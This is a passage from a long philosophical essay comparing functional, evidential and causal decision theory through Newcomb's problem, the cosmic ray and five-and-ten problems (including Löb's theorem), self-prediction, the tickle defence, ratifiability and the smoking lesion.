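Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, replied to MacAskill in the comments under the critique. Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on her decision function. He sees no clear reason to one-box in a problem that is evidential but not functional. MacAskill had already considered this answer and thought it conceded too much, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. That is true of people who one-box because one-boxers get rich, but less clearly true of everyone, since Neal thinks the right choice does depend on whether there is a simulation.

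Demski also suggests that shared nationality may create some dependence between choices after all. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that the tale is part of why a particular Scottish agent two-boxes. If she imagines her reasoning ending in one-boxing instead, she should perhaps imagine that the other readers of the tale one-box too. Suppose also that the predictor forecasts whatever most Scots do. If 55% of Scots two-box, a shift of ten percentage points changes the forecast. If 80% two-box, the same shift does not change it, and she should take both boxes.

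On this answer, dependence comes in degrees, which fits the formula with s. The theory also leaves much to judgement, since someone has to decide whether the readers of a fairy tale share enough of her reasoning for their choices to change with hers. Demski grants that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than its supporters would like. He treats MacAskill's cases as extra requirements for a future account of the theory's hypotheticals, so the theory has no settled verdict on them yet.

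### Is there a sharp line between a cause and a predictor?

MacAskill next describes a physical condition that inclines people to one-box and also mechanically causes money to be put in the opaque box. An agent following functional decision theory takes both boxes. In a second version, another agent examines the condition and fills the box if the condition is the kind that inclines people to one-box. MacAskill presumes that a functional decision theorist will now recommend one-boxing, because a predictor is involved, and he finds it arbitrary that adding an intermediary should matter so much.

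Functional theorists can reply that an agent who merely checks for a physical condition is like one who checks for blue eyes, so a functional agent can take both boxes in both versions. MacAskill's second form of the argument is harder to answer. He imagines a sequence of cases in which the condition becomes more and more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor reasoning about the agent. Somewhere along the sequence the theory's recommendation must switch from two boxes to one, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

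Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse their ranking. Causal decision theory has them too, for example when a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in and someone slightly alters the coin's bias.

This reply is stronger if dependence comes in degrees than if it is all or nothing. If s grows gradually along MacAskill's sequence, so does the advantage of one-boxing, and the two acts are worth the same at the point where the recommendation switches, which should trouble nobody. If dependence is all or nothing, one small physical change takes the agent from a case where two-boxing is better by $1,000 to a case where one-boxing is better by $979,000, assuming a predictor with 99% accuracy. Demski's examples do not make such a large jump in value look natural.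 Functional theorists therefore need dependence to come in degrees, or at least need an agent to be uncertain about it. A theory of similarity between algorithms would have to provide the degrees.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like a familiar one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the familiar one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. He thinks there are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs is a matter of interpretation. The same would apply to an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so whether she should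 take one box or both would depend on how the predictor's symbols are interpreted.

The calculator example alone does not establish this. Under either reading, both displays depend on the sum, and anyone who knows how the displays are related can work out one from the other. If a twin reasons in the same way as the agent and only the labels on their buttons differ, the twin's choice still depends on the agent's function, even though the twin presses "defect" whenever the agent presses "cooperate". Dependence doesn't require identical outputs, and a functional agent can take a known reversal into account.

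MacAskill raises a more general version of the worry, which changing the notation does not remove. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes a function if its physical states can be mapped onto the steps of the computation. Such mappings are easy to find, so almost any complex system computes many functions at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match the structure of the agent's decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. That would alter her estimate of each option for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

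Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude cases like this, and he calls them one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thinks other parts of philosophy need the same facts about computation. For example, anyone who holds that having a mind consists in performing certain computations must be able to say which computations a brain performs. This argument will reassure only those who accept that view of the mind. Demski adds that Bayesians already accept that reasonable people can assign different probabilities, so dependence could be subjective in a similar way, though he admits that less indeterminacy would be better. Subjective dependence would change what FDT offers, because two agents with the same evidence could disagree about whether a predictor depends on them without either being mistaken.

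### Simulations that might be the agent

Although Neal is a causal theorist, he agrees with functional theorists that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. When the predictor uses categories, he recommends taking both boxes. To make this intuitive, he describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Everyone's opaque box holds the million if most people one-box, and otherwise nobody's does.

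Suppose a participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, thinks both equally likely and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, her credence in the 70% share rises to 0.7. An evidential agent therefore values one box at $700,000 and both at $301,000. But one participant's choice clearly does not put money in everyone's box, and Neal hopes this makes it easier to see why the evidence should not guide her. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is closer to this problem than to the original one, and recommends defecting if, as is usually assumed, the players care only about their own payoffs. A functional agent would first ask how many of the other participants reason as she does, and would take one box if there are enough of them to decide the majority.

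Neal's advice changes when the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, and he assumes a view of the mind on which the simulation would be conscious. Someone deliberating about the boxes could not then tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box instead of both costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. A causal agent who cares about the real participant and gives each possibility a probability of one half expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box. Causal decision theory therefore recommends one-boxing in this case, without appealing to subjunctive dependence.

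This calculation assumes that the simulated participant wants the real one to be rich. If she doesn't, she should decide as though she were real, and causal and evidential agents disagree in the usual way. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because she can never be sure that she isn't the real participant. He also says that if the simulation were not conscious, he would treat it like a prediction from categories and take both boxes. A functional agent would still take one box, because a process doesn't need to be conscious to compute her decision function.

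The argument also gives a selfish causal agent no reason to cooperate with her twin. Even if she cannot tell which of the two she is, she gains $1,000 by defecting in either position, and her choice does not cause her twin's. So Neal's version of causal decision theory agrees with FDT about conscious simulations but not about twins.

### Evidence about agents who never meet

A recent mathematical theory of learning agents supports the evidential side. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are trying to predict. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including its own behavior and everyone else's. The agent can therefore learn about others from its own actions and about itself from theirs.

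Meulemans and colleagues identify two ways agents become similar. They can share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built from the same base model, or they can independently arrive at the same solution to a problem. An embedded agent who believes that another agent resembles her takes her own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, so two identical copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier work, some of it by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, often assumed that agents could read each other's source code, or gave them a single score for their similarity. Embedded agents need neither, because they learn the similarity as part of their general model of the world.

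Two results support this more strongly than a stipulation about twins would. If an agent's hypotheses include the true one, her predictions converge on the truth. Groups of such agents settle into behavior that is nearly optimal for each agent given her own beliefs, including her beliefs about how her choices correlate with everyone else's. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent who starts out giving simpler universes a higher probability will expect some correlation between herself and her surroundings, because a universe whose inhabitants resemble one another takes less information to describe and so counts as simpler.

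These results give an evidential agent a principled way to set p and q when she has no record of past pairs. They give weaker support for acting on those numbers. The agents in the theory choose by conditioning on their own acts, so a correlation can lead them to cooperate, but a causal theorist could accept all their predictions and still defect. The theory also measures similarity by how much information one agent's behavior carries about another's. Either shared upbringing or shared reasoning can produce that information, so the measure does not distinguish between the two, and FDT depends on that distinction.

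The formulas for twins contain no term for distance, so the same reasoning applies to agents who will never exchange a signal. Suppose each agent cares about what happens in the others' regions and can do the others a favour by acting in her own. She loses 1,000 units of value by doing the favour and gains 10 from each favour the others do. If there are 10,000 others, an evidential agent does the favour if that raises the probability of each of theirs by more than 0.01. With a million others, the threshold is 0.0001. A functional agent has the same thresholds but applies them to the proportion of the others she expects to be computing her function. Neither agent could ever check her estimate against a record of what the others did. The evidential agent would have to rely on a general expectation that similar agents are common. The functional agent would need an argument that minds with separate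 histories arrive at the same way of deciding, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two species might.

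## What if the agent already expects to choose one way?

So far the agent has supposed that she takes each act without asking how likely she is to take it. But people know a lot about themselves, so she may be almost sure of her choice before she makes it. An evidential agent's credence about her own act can determine what she does, because the conditional probabilities she relies on depend partly on that credence.

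### Certain of taking the $1

Suppose an evidential agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill is certain that she will take the $1. She then gives taking the $100 a probability of zero, so she cannot condition on it without dividing by zero. EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, leaves such an act out of the comparison. Only the $1 remains, so she takes it.

Her belief turns out to be true only because she holds it. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that extreme enough credences about her own acts can lead an evidential agent to do anything, whatever else she knows. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she takes both boxes if she starts out certain that she will. Causal and functional agents don't have this difficulty, because they intervene instead of conditioning.

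An evidentialist can avoid dividing by zero if she treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek prefers this approach for general reasons. The agent could then be certain that she will take the $1 and still assign probability 1 to being $100 richer given that she takes the $100. But the laws of probability would equally allow her to expect disaster given that she takes the $100, so this approach doesn't ensure that her conditional probabilities are sensible.

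Defenders of EDT usually reply that nobody should be completely certain of her own choice because, at the very least, a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which this small doubt does not help EDT.

### The cosmic ray problem

The agent again chooses between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance, say one in a million, of making her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If that happens, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

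Let c be her credence that she would take the $1 if no ray struck. She can end up with the $100 in two ways. Either she was going to take the $1 and a ray struck, or she was going to take the $100 and no ray struck. Therefore

P(ray | takes $100) = 0.000001c / [0.000001c + 0.999999(1 − c)]

V(take $100) = $100 − $1,000 × P(ray | takes $100)

For the values of c below, taking the $1 is worth about $1.

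| Credence c that she would otherwise take the $1 | P(ray given that she takes the $100) | V(take $100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | $100.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | $99.00 |
| 0.99999 | 0.091 | $9.09 |
| 0.999999 | 0.5 | −$400 |
| 1 | 1 | −$900 |

The $100 is worth $99 more than the $1, so she prefers the $1 only if taking the $100 makes a $1,000 hospital bill at least 9.9% likely. This happens when c is greater than about 0.999991.

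An agent above that threshold takes the $1 unless a ray interferes. Whenever she ends up with the $100, a ray has struck, and she loses $900 overall. Her experience therefore supports her belief that taking the $100 goes with hospital bills. She can keep giving up $99 at every choice without seeing evidence that she is making a mistake.

If she is almost certain that she would take the $100, that belief also confirms itself. Finding herself with the $1 would be strong evidence of a ray, so taking the $1 is worth about −$999, and she takes the $100. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose work Hájek describes, models deliberation as a process in which an agent repeatedly raises her credence in the options that look better than her present state of indecision. In this process, a starting c of 0.9 would fall towards 0 and she would take the $100, while a starting c of 0.999995 would rise towards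 1 and she would take the $1.

Nearly every starting credence therefore leads to the $100. But the threshold is so close to 1 only because the rays are rare. If one choice in a hundred went wrong in this way, a credence of about 0.92 would be enough to lead her to take the $1.

### Why a functional agent takes the $100

In a functional agent's graph, her act depends on D, the output of her decision function, and on whether a ray strikes. No arrow runs from D to the ray, so the probability of a strike stays at one in a million whichever output she considers. If she sets D to "take the $100", she almost certainly gets $100, with a one-in-a-million chance of getting $1 and a hospital bill. That is worth about $99.999. Setting D to "take the $1" is worth about $0.999. Neither calculation uses her credence c.

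Yudkowsky and Soares imagine telling a functional agent that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her. She ignores the warning and takes the $100, which shows that the warning was false. A causal agent does the same. An evidential agent who believes the warning takes the $1, which makes the warning true.

The ray example serves functional theorists better than Death on Olympus with the seasonal wind. The wind brings people and Death together whatever the agent decides, so an evidentialist can reasonably say the agent should take it into account. But the correlation between rays and taking the $100 bill exists only because the agent keeps choosing the $1. It would disappear if she stopped, so it is a poor reason for her to continue.

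### Where would such a belief come from?

Evidentialists can object that nothing in the story justifies a credence of 0.999991. The agent knows she prefers $100 to $1, which is good evidence that she would take the $100. An agent whose credences are bad enough will choose badly if she follows any theory that relies on them.

This objection has some force, but the evidentialist cannot say that the belief is inaccurate. Once the agent acts on it, it is true and her experience supports it. The fault must lie in how she formed the belief, and EDT has no rule about that, since it takes her credences as given and requires only that they obey the laws of probability.

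She might also get the belief from someone else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) points out that a reliable predictor may tell an agent its forecast. If she would fulfil any of several forecasts on hearing it, the predictor can control her by choosing which one to announce. In the cosmic ray problem, she could fulfil either "you will take the $1 unless a ray strikes" or "you will take the $100 unless a ray strikes". When rays are rare, she will fulfil the $1 forecast only if she thinks the predictor is wrong less than about once in 110,000 times. The required accuracy is much lower when her choices often go wrong.

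### Can a deliberating agent predict herself?

Another way out is to say that an agent should have no credences about her own acts while she is deciding. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defends a principle of this sort, that an adequate model of a decision contains no probabilities for the acts under consideration. He argues that such probabilities play no role in the choice. An agent chooses the act she likes best, and how much she likes it depends on what she thinks will result from it and how much she would like those results, not on how likely she is to perform it.

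Spohn also argues that the odds at which an agent will bet on her own choice don't show how probable she thinks that choice is, as betting odds usually do for other events. Suppose someone offers our agent a bet that she will take the $1. If winning would gain her more than $99, she accepts the bet and takes the $1. Otherwise, she takes the $100. Her decision depends on how much she would win, regardless of the odds.

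The principle also rules out some credences about events other than the agent's own acts. If she has an unconditional credence in an event, and different credences in it given each of two acts, she can calculate her credence that she will perform each act. In Newcomb's problem, if her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.5 overall, 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, her credence that she will one-box must be (0.5 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.5. Spohn accepts that a deliberating agent can have no unconditional credence in any event if her credence in it is different given different acts.

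He therefore rejects Jeffrey's version of EDT, which assigns probabilities to acts. He prefers Peter Fishburn's model, in which the agent has, for each act, a separate set of credences about its consequences. An evidentialist could easily adopt this model, because V uses only conditional credences.

The principle also changes the cosmic ray problem. Spohn counts something as an act only if, in the model, it is completely under the agent's control. If a ray might prevent the agent from taking the $100, then taking it is not an act, but deciding to take it might be. Given that she *decides* to take the $100, the probability of a ray is still one in a million, so an evidential agent decides to take it. This works well for rays that interfere with her hand, but not for a ray that damages her reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent who almost always takes the left-hand path and believes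 that she would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits and made her insane, so even the decision to go right is evidence of damage for her.

Isaac Levi reached a similar view by a different argument, with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) considers an agent who prefers one option to another and can also bet on which she will choose. Suppose the bet pays $10 if she takes the $100. She should be willing to pay any price up to $10, because she can make sure of winning by doing what she wants anyway. If her credence is the rate at which she would bet, she must be certain that she will take the $100. But Levi holds that something is an option for her only if, as far as she knows, she might choose it. Taking the $1 would then no longer be an option, and the principles of rational choice would have no option to rule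 out. He concludes that the credences an agent uses to calculate expected value should not cover her own options. He grants that she could have credences of some other kind about her choice, but thinks they would be useless to her in deliberating.

Levi was replying to Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), which had criticised both arguments. On Levi's account, Rabinowicz objected that an agent's willingness to accept a bet together with an act does not show what she would pay for the bet alone. Levi answered that someone who can choose both the act and the bet has no separate price for the bet. A separate price makes sense only when she isn't choosing the act, and then there is no deliberation for prediction to interfere with.

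Hájek rejects the link between credences and betting rates, because placing a bet can change how likely the agent is to win it. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He also points out that an agent can be sure she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and that the purpose of deliberating is to find out. Even if she is certain she will choose red wine, she is still able to choose white. These are good replies to Levi, whose argument depends on both the betting rate and an unusually narrow sense of "option".

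One of Hájek's objections concerns correlated agents. If an agent is sure that her twin will choose as she does, her credence about the twin's act must equal her credence about her own. A ban on credences about her own act while she deliberates therefore also rules out credences about the twin's, so she would have to give up her opinion about the twin when she began to deliberate and could recover it only when she stopped. Spohn and Levi can accept this, since an evidential agent needs only the two conditional credences, p and q, to decide whether to cooperate. It is still odd that thinking about her own decision would make her lose an opinion about someone else's.

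*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a more conciliatory reply to Levi, which concedes that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. The reply denies that preventing it requires a ban on self-prediction, because the probability of an act does not enter into the calculation of its own expected utility. That is true of the formula for V, but in the cosmic ray problem P(ray | takes $100) varies with c, so an evidential agent's expectation about her choice affects the calculation indirectly. Allowing her to predict herself therefore leaves her open to the trap, unless something else rules out the bad credence.

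Philosophers still disagree about Levi's slogan. Liu and Price defend it by appealing to *transparency*, a special feature of the way people know their own present states of mind. They list Arif Ahmed, James Joyce and Rabinowicz among those who think the slogan is false or poorly supported. Ahmed is a leading defender of EDT, so not all evidentialists want to defend the theory with this slogan.

### Learning by trying each act

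An agent could also correct her conditional credences by experiment. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *epsilon-exploration*, in which she takes each act with some small probability, whatever she thinks of it. Suppose she faces the bills many times and tries the $100 once in every thousand choices. She then takes the $100 far more often as a trial than because of a ray. Once she takes this into account, c is at most 0.999, and she values the $100 at $99. One trial in 100,000 would be just enough.

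She must not be able to predict the trials, because if she could, she might treat them as a special case and learn nothing from them about her ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever she becomes too sure that she will take one act, she should take another.

They also show how this method can mislead her. Suppose she is applying for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing may turn out well as a rare random act, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single lapse is worth punishing. But if stealing were her settled habit, nobody would hire her.

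Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the predictor foresees the agent's usual choice but not her random trials. Suppose she usually takes one box. When she randomly tries taking both, the opaque box is full and she gets $1,001,000. She concludes that two-boxing pays better and makes it her habit. The predictor then starts leaving the opaque box empty, so when she randomly tries one-boxing she gets nothing, and she does not switch back. Exploration solves the cosmic ray problem for an evidential agent, but here it removes the correlation between her choice and the prediction that made her one-box.

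### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a program that can inspect its own source code can hardly avoid being certain of its choice in advance. Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If the program is deterministic, its output on a given input is a logical truth, so an ideal reasoner who knew the code would know the output too. Conditioning on any other output would then mean dividing by zero.

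An agent might try to prove what each act leads to, instead of using probabilities. In the *five-and-ten problem*, the agent can take $5 or $10, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent, A, and the universe, U, as two programs that have access to each other's code. U pays whatever amount A takes. A spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if A takes $5 then U pays x, and if A takes $10 then U pays y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

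This looks like a sensible design, since $10 is plainly better. Yet if the search is long enough, A always takes $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a system of proof can show that *if* a statement P is provable, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

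□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if A takes $5 then U pays $5, and if A takes $10 then U pays $0". The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose P is provable. A's search is long enough to find the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, A takes $5.
2. U then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take $10. In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
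4. A knows both programs, so it can go through these steps and prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds the proof and takes $5.

Every step is valid and P is true, but the mistake is using P to choose. The claim that taking $10 pays nothing is true only because A does not take $10, so it does not describe what taking $10 would achieve. As in the cosmic ray problem, the agent avoids the better act because of a claim that is true only while she avoids it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*.

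A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states one, from Andrew Critch's 2019 work, and applies it to a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of this program play each other with a long enough search, both find the proof and cooperate. The same reasoning that costs one agent $5 therefore lets correlated agents cooperate without any assumption that they will.

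Changing the order of the search gives only limited protection. Suppose A looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one that compares the two payoffs. In this simple universe, it finds the correct comparison quickly and takes $10. But if someone rewrites U so that it pays the same amounts in a way that is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so A may find the spurious one first. Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent who is 95% sure that she faces this problem can still make the same mistake when she reasons about the case where she does.

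*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a stronger repair, in which the agent must be willing to defy any proof about what she will do. If she finds a proof that she will not take the $10, she takes the $10. This blocks the first step above, because a proof of P would let her prove that she takes $5, and she would then take $10 instead. As long as her proof system is consistent, no such proof exists, so she never has to act on this rule. Like exploration, the rule prevents her from becoming too sure of one act.

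### Which versions of functional decision theory are at risk?

The trap can arise in any version of FDT in which the agent evaluates an output by what she can prove follows from it. If she can prove that her function does not return "take the $10", then in ordinary logic anything follows from the supposition that it does. Such a version needs the rule of defiance or a different account of what follows from what.

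A version of FDT that conditions on the logical fact D = a has the same weakness as EDT. If the agent is certain that D is "take the $5", she cannot condition on "take the $10". If she has a little doubt, her conditional credences may still be absurd, as they were in the cosmic ray problem.

The graph-based version of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares use handles the five-and-ten problem correctly as long as the graph is right. The arrows run from D to the act and from the act to the payment, so setting D to "take the $10" makes the payment $10, even if the agent has already proved that D has another value. But if the agent had to infer the arrows from what she could prove about her own output, a spurious proof could give her a wrong graph, and she would then base correct calculations on it.

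Agents might instead learn which acts earn high rewards without proving anything about themselves. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the assumption that a rational agent knows every logical truth. Their agent considers hypotheses that recommend acts and predict the resulting rewards. She tests every hypothesis she can compute efficiently infinitely often, and follows those that correctly predict high rewards. If she faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, a hypothesis that recommends taking $10 and predicts a $10 reward will be correct whenever she tests it, and she will still test it even if she has a proof that taking $10 earns nothing.

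This approach needs a long series of similar choices, so it gives little guidance for a single decision. It also doesn't determine what correlated agents will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which describes the range of strategies that such agents can settle into when they play one another. Theorems of this kind usually allow many outcomes, good and bad, so two agents that have each learned to take the larger bill may still fail to cooperate.

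## What if the agent does not know her own desires or dispositions?

An evidential agent can trap herself by being too sure of what she will do, as in the cosmic ray problem, but she can also go wrong by knowing too little about herself. If a hidden trait influences both her choice and something else she cares about, her choice is evidence about the trait, and she may give up something she wants because doing so is evidence of a better outcome. People are often unsure what they want, what they are disposed to do, or how they will decide. Evidentialists have long argued that a rational agent knows enough about herself to avoid the problem.

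### The smoking lesion

The usual example comes from a 1980 book by Brian Skyrms, and Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on it. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but smokers get it more often because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000, even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

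In the simplest version, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then

V(refrain) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(smoke) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, and an agent who conditions on her act alone refrains. She would refrain even if the correlation were far weaker. The lesion raises her chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, which costs her $980,000 in expectation, so it is enough that smoking makes the lesion 0.11 percentage points more likely than refraining does.

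A causal agent smokes, because refraining would not change her chance of cancer. Most people think this is clearly right, and causal theorists use the case to argue that one-boxing, like refraining, must be wrong. Yudkowsky replied by asking which binding commitments a causal agent would make in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor made its forecast, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she would not commit to never smoking, even before any cancer developed, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking and be no safer. The two problems therefore differ even by causal standards. This is a reason to doubt that the same verdict must hold in both, though it doesn't show that she should one-box once the predictor has left.

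### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational evidential agent would smoke after all. His argument is known as the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the urge to smoke that she can feel. It has four steps.

1. The lesion makes people more likely to smoke only by making them want to.
2. The agent knows how much she wants to smoke.
3. Her desire therefore screens off her act from the lesion: once she knows what she wants, learning that she smokes would tell her nothing more about whether she has it.
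4. Her chance of cancer is then the same given either act, and smoking is better by $1,000.

Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it and 10% of people without it crave cigarettes. An agent who notices a craving raises her credence in the lesion from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes her chance of cancer 0.892. Refraining is then worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000. The craving has already raised her estimate of her cancer risk, and refraining won't lower it. Neal's participant, who took both boxes once she knew which category she was in, reasoned the same way.

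The defence works only if the first premise is almost exactly true. Suppose that the lesion also weakens self-control in a way nobody can feel, so that among people with the craving, 55% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 50% of those without it. The agent's credence that she has the lesion is then about 0.908 given that she smokes and 0.890 given that she refrains. That small difference is worth nearly $18,000 to her, so she refrains.

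The second premise depends on how the problem is stated. A contributor to the online discussion *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* points out that in some versions the agent can check whether she enjoys smoking, in others she can't, and there is no agreed version. Another difficulty raised there is that a lesion might damage her ability to reason, which could make some strategies impossible for her to carry out. It would then be unclear what it means to say that she should follow them.

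A more ambitious defence lets the agent observe her deliberation as well as her desires. At each stage she knows which act currently looks better to her, and she treats that as further evidence about the hidden trait. The defence works only if the correlation disappears before she decides, and critics have used models of deliberation to argue that it need not. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, introspection does break the correlation in some deliberative processes. Under this proposal, which he calls modest, the defence depends on how an agent deliberates as well as on what she knows at the start.

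### What the defence does to one-boxing

The tickle defence can also make an evidentialist take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which she may not want. Suppose the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can detect in herself. Once she notices her inclination, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the tickle defence can produce a version of EDT that recommends smoking, but they say that this version also recommends two-boxing.

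She can avoid this result if the predictor knew more than she can observe. Suppose noticing her inclination to one-box would prompt her to take both boxes. A predictor who modelled her whole deliberation would have foreseen the change of mind and left the box empty, so her early inclination does not screen off her final choice from the prediction. The lesion, by contrast, only gives her a desire and has no further connection with what she decides to do about it. An evidential agent can therefore consistently smoke and one-box, provided that she can feel everything through which the lesion works and cannot observe everything the predictor used.

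The tickle defence brings an evidential agent closer to functional decision theory, though for a different reason. She ignores a correlation when something she knows about herself already accounts for it, while a functional agent ignores a correlation when it doesn't run through her decision function. *Is EDT correct*, a forum post, asks whether evidential decision theory makes any wrong decisions once the tickle defence is allowed, and whether it then differs from theories that reason about logical facts. The post tries to separate them with a case in which one unknown physical law influences both whether the agent chews gum and how many planets exist, but argues that the case fails to do so. If the law affects her choice through a liking for gum that she can feel, then once she has felt it, chewing gives her no further evidence about the planets.

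### Ratifiability

Jeffrey tried another repair in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He separated deciding on an act from performing it. The agent supposes that she has made a final decision to perform one act, and works out what performing each of her options would be worth given that decision. Her decision is *ratifiable* if no other option is worth more than the act she decided on. Jeffrey's rule was to choose a ratifiable act.

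In Newcomb's problem, the decision itself tells her what the predictor probably forecast, and the movement of her hand adds no more evidence. The values are:

| Final decision | Value of then taking one box | Value of then taking both | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

The table for the smoking lesion is the same, with refraining in place of taking one box and smoking in place of taking both. Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent should therefore smoke in the lesion case and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

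An agent who follows functional decision theory would not accept this test, because the forecast stays fixed while her action differs from her decision. She ignores such slips when she compares her options.

Jeffrey's rule also fails to select any act in some problems. An agent who has decided to climb Mount Olympus expects to meet Death there and get 500, but going to either city would then be worth 1,000. If she has decided on a city, she expects Death in that city and would rather be in the other. None of her three options is ratifiable, so the rule removes the evidentialist's reason for climbing without recommending another act.

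Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the tickle defence and ratifiability can both be understood as ways of choosing the agent's credences. On this reading, both change what she believes about herself but keep the formula for V the same. In Newcomb's problem, both push her credence that she will one-box to zero, which removes one-boxing from the options she compares.

### Two sets of desires, two decision functions

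A functional agent concludes that she should smoke even when she doesn't know what she wants. Her goals are among the inputs to her decision function, so the lesion can determine which goals her brain supplies but can't change what the function returns for given goals. Yudkowsky and Soares represent this with two possible sets of utilities, in which smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't.

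Call the function's output for someone with the lesion S and its output for someone without it R. The agent smokes if she has the lesion and S is "smoke", or if she lacks it and R is "smoke". She can't tell which of the two computations she is running. Let p be her credence that she has the lesion and q her credence that R is "smoke". If she does have the lesion, she intervenes on S and values every outcome by her own desires, although she can't identify them as the desires of someone with the lesion. Her scores are

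F(smoke) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + $1,000q)

F(refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + $1,000q)

The $10,000 is the value of her 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of her 99% chance without it. Setting S does not change p, so the scores differ only by p × $1,000. If p is 0.5 and q is 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000. The gain is only $500 because there is a 50% chance that she lacks the lesion, in which case her body follows R and her conclusion has no effect.

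Someone without the lesion intervenes on R instead. Smoking would lose her (1 − p) × $1, so she refrains. In a population of functional agents, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Each smoker could infer from her choice that she almost certainly has cancer, but she smokes anyway because she would have had the lesion even if her function had returned "refrain".

She can calculate with desires she cannot identify, which is strange. Eells objected that the problem is contrived once it is fully specified, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree, adding that it is unfair to EDT. If the evidential agent lives among people who also follow EDT, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Her credences are accurate only if the people around her decide differently, and the story also requires that she not know this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion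 "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers replace it with cases such as one about blackmail, where knowing her desires does not help an evidential agent. The wiki entry *Smoking Lesion* also calls the usual presentation needlessly confusing, and says that only "naive" EDT recommends not smoking.

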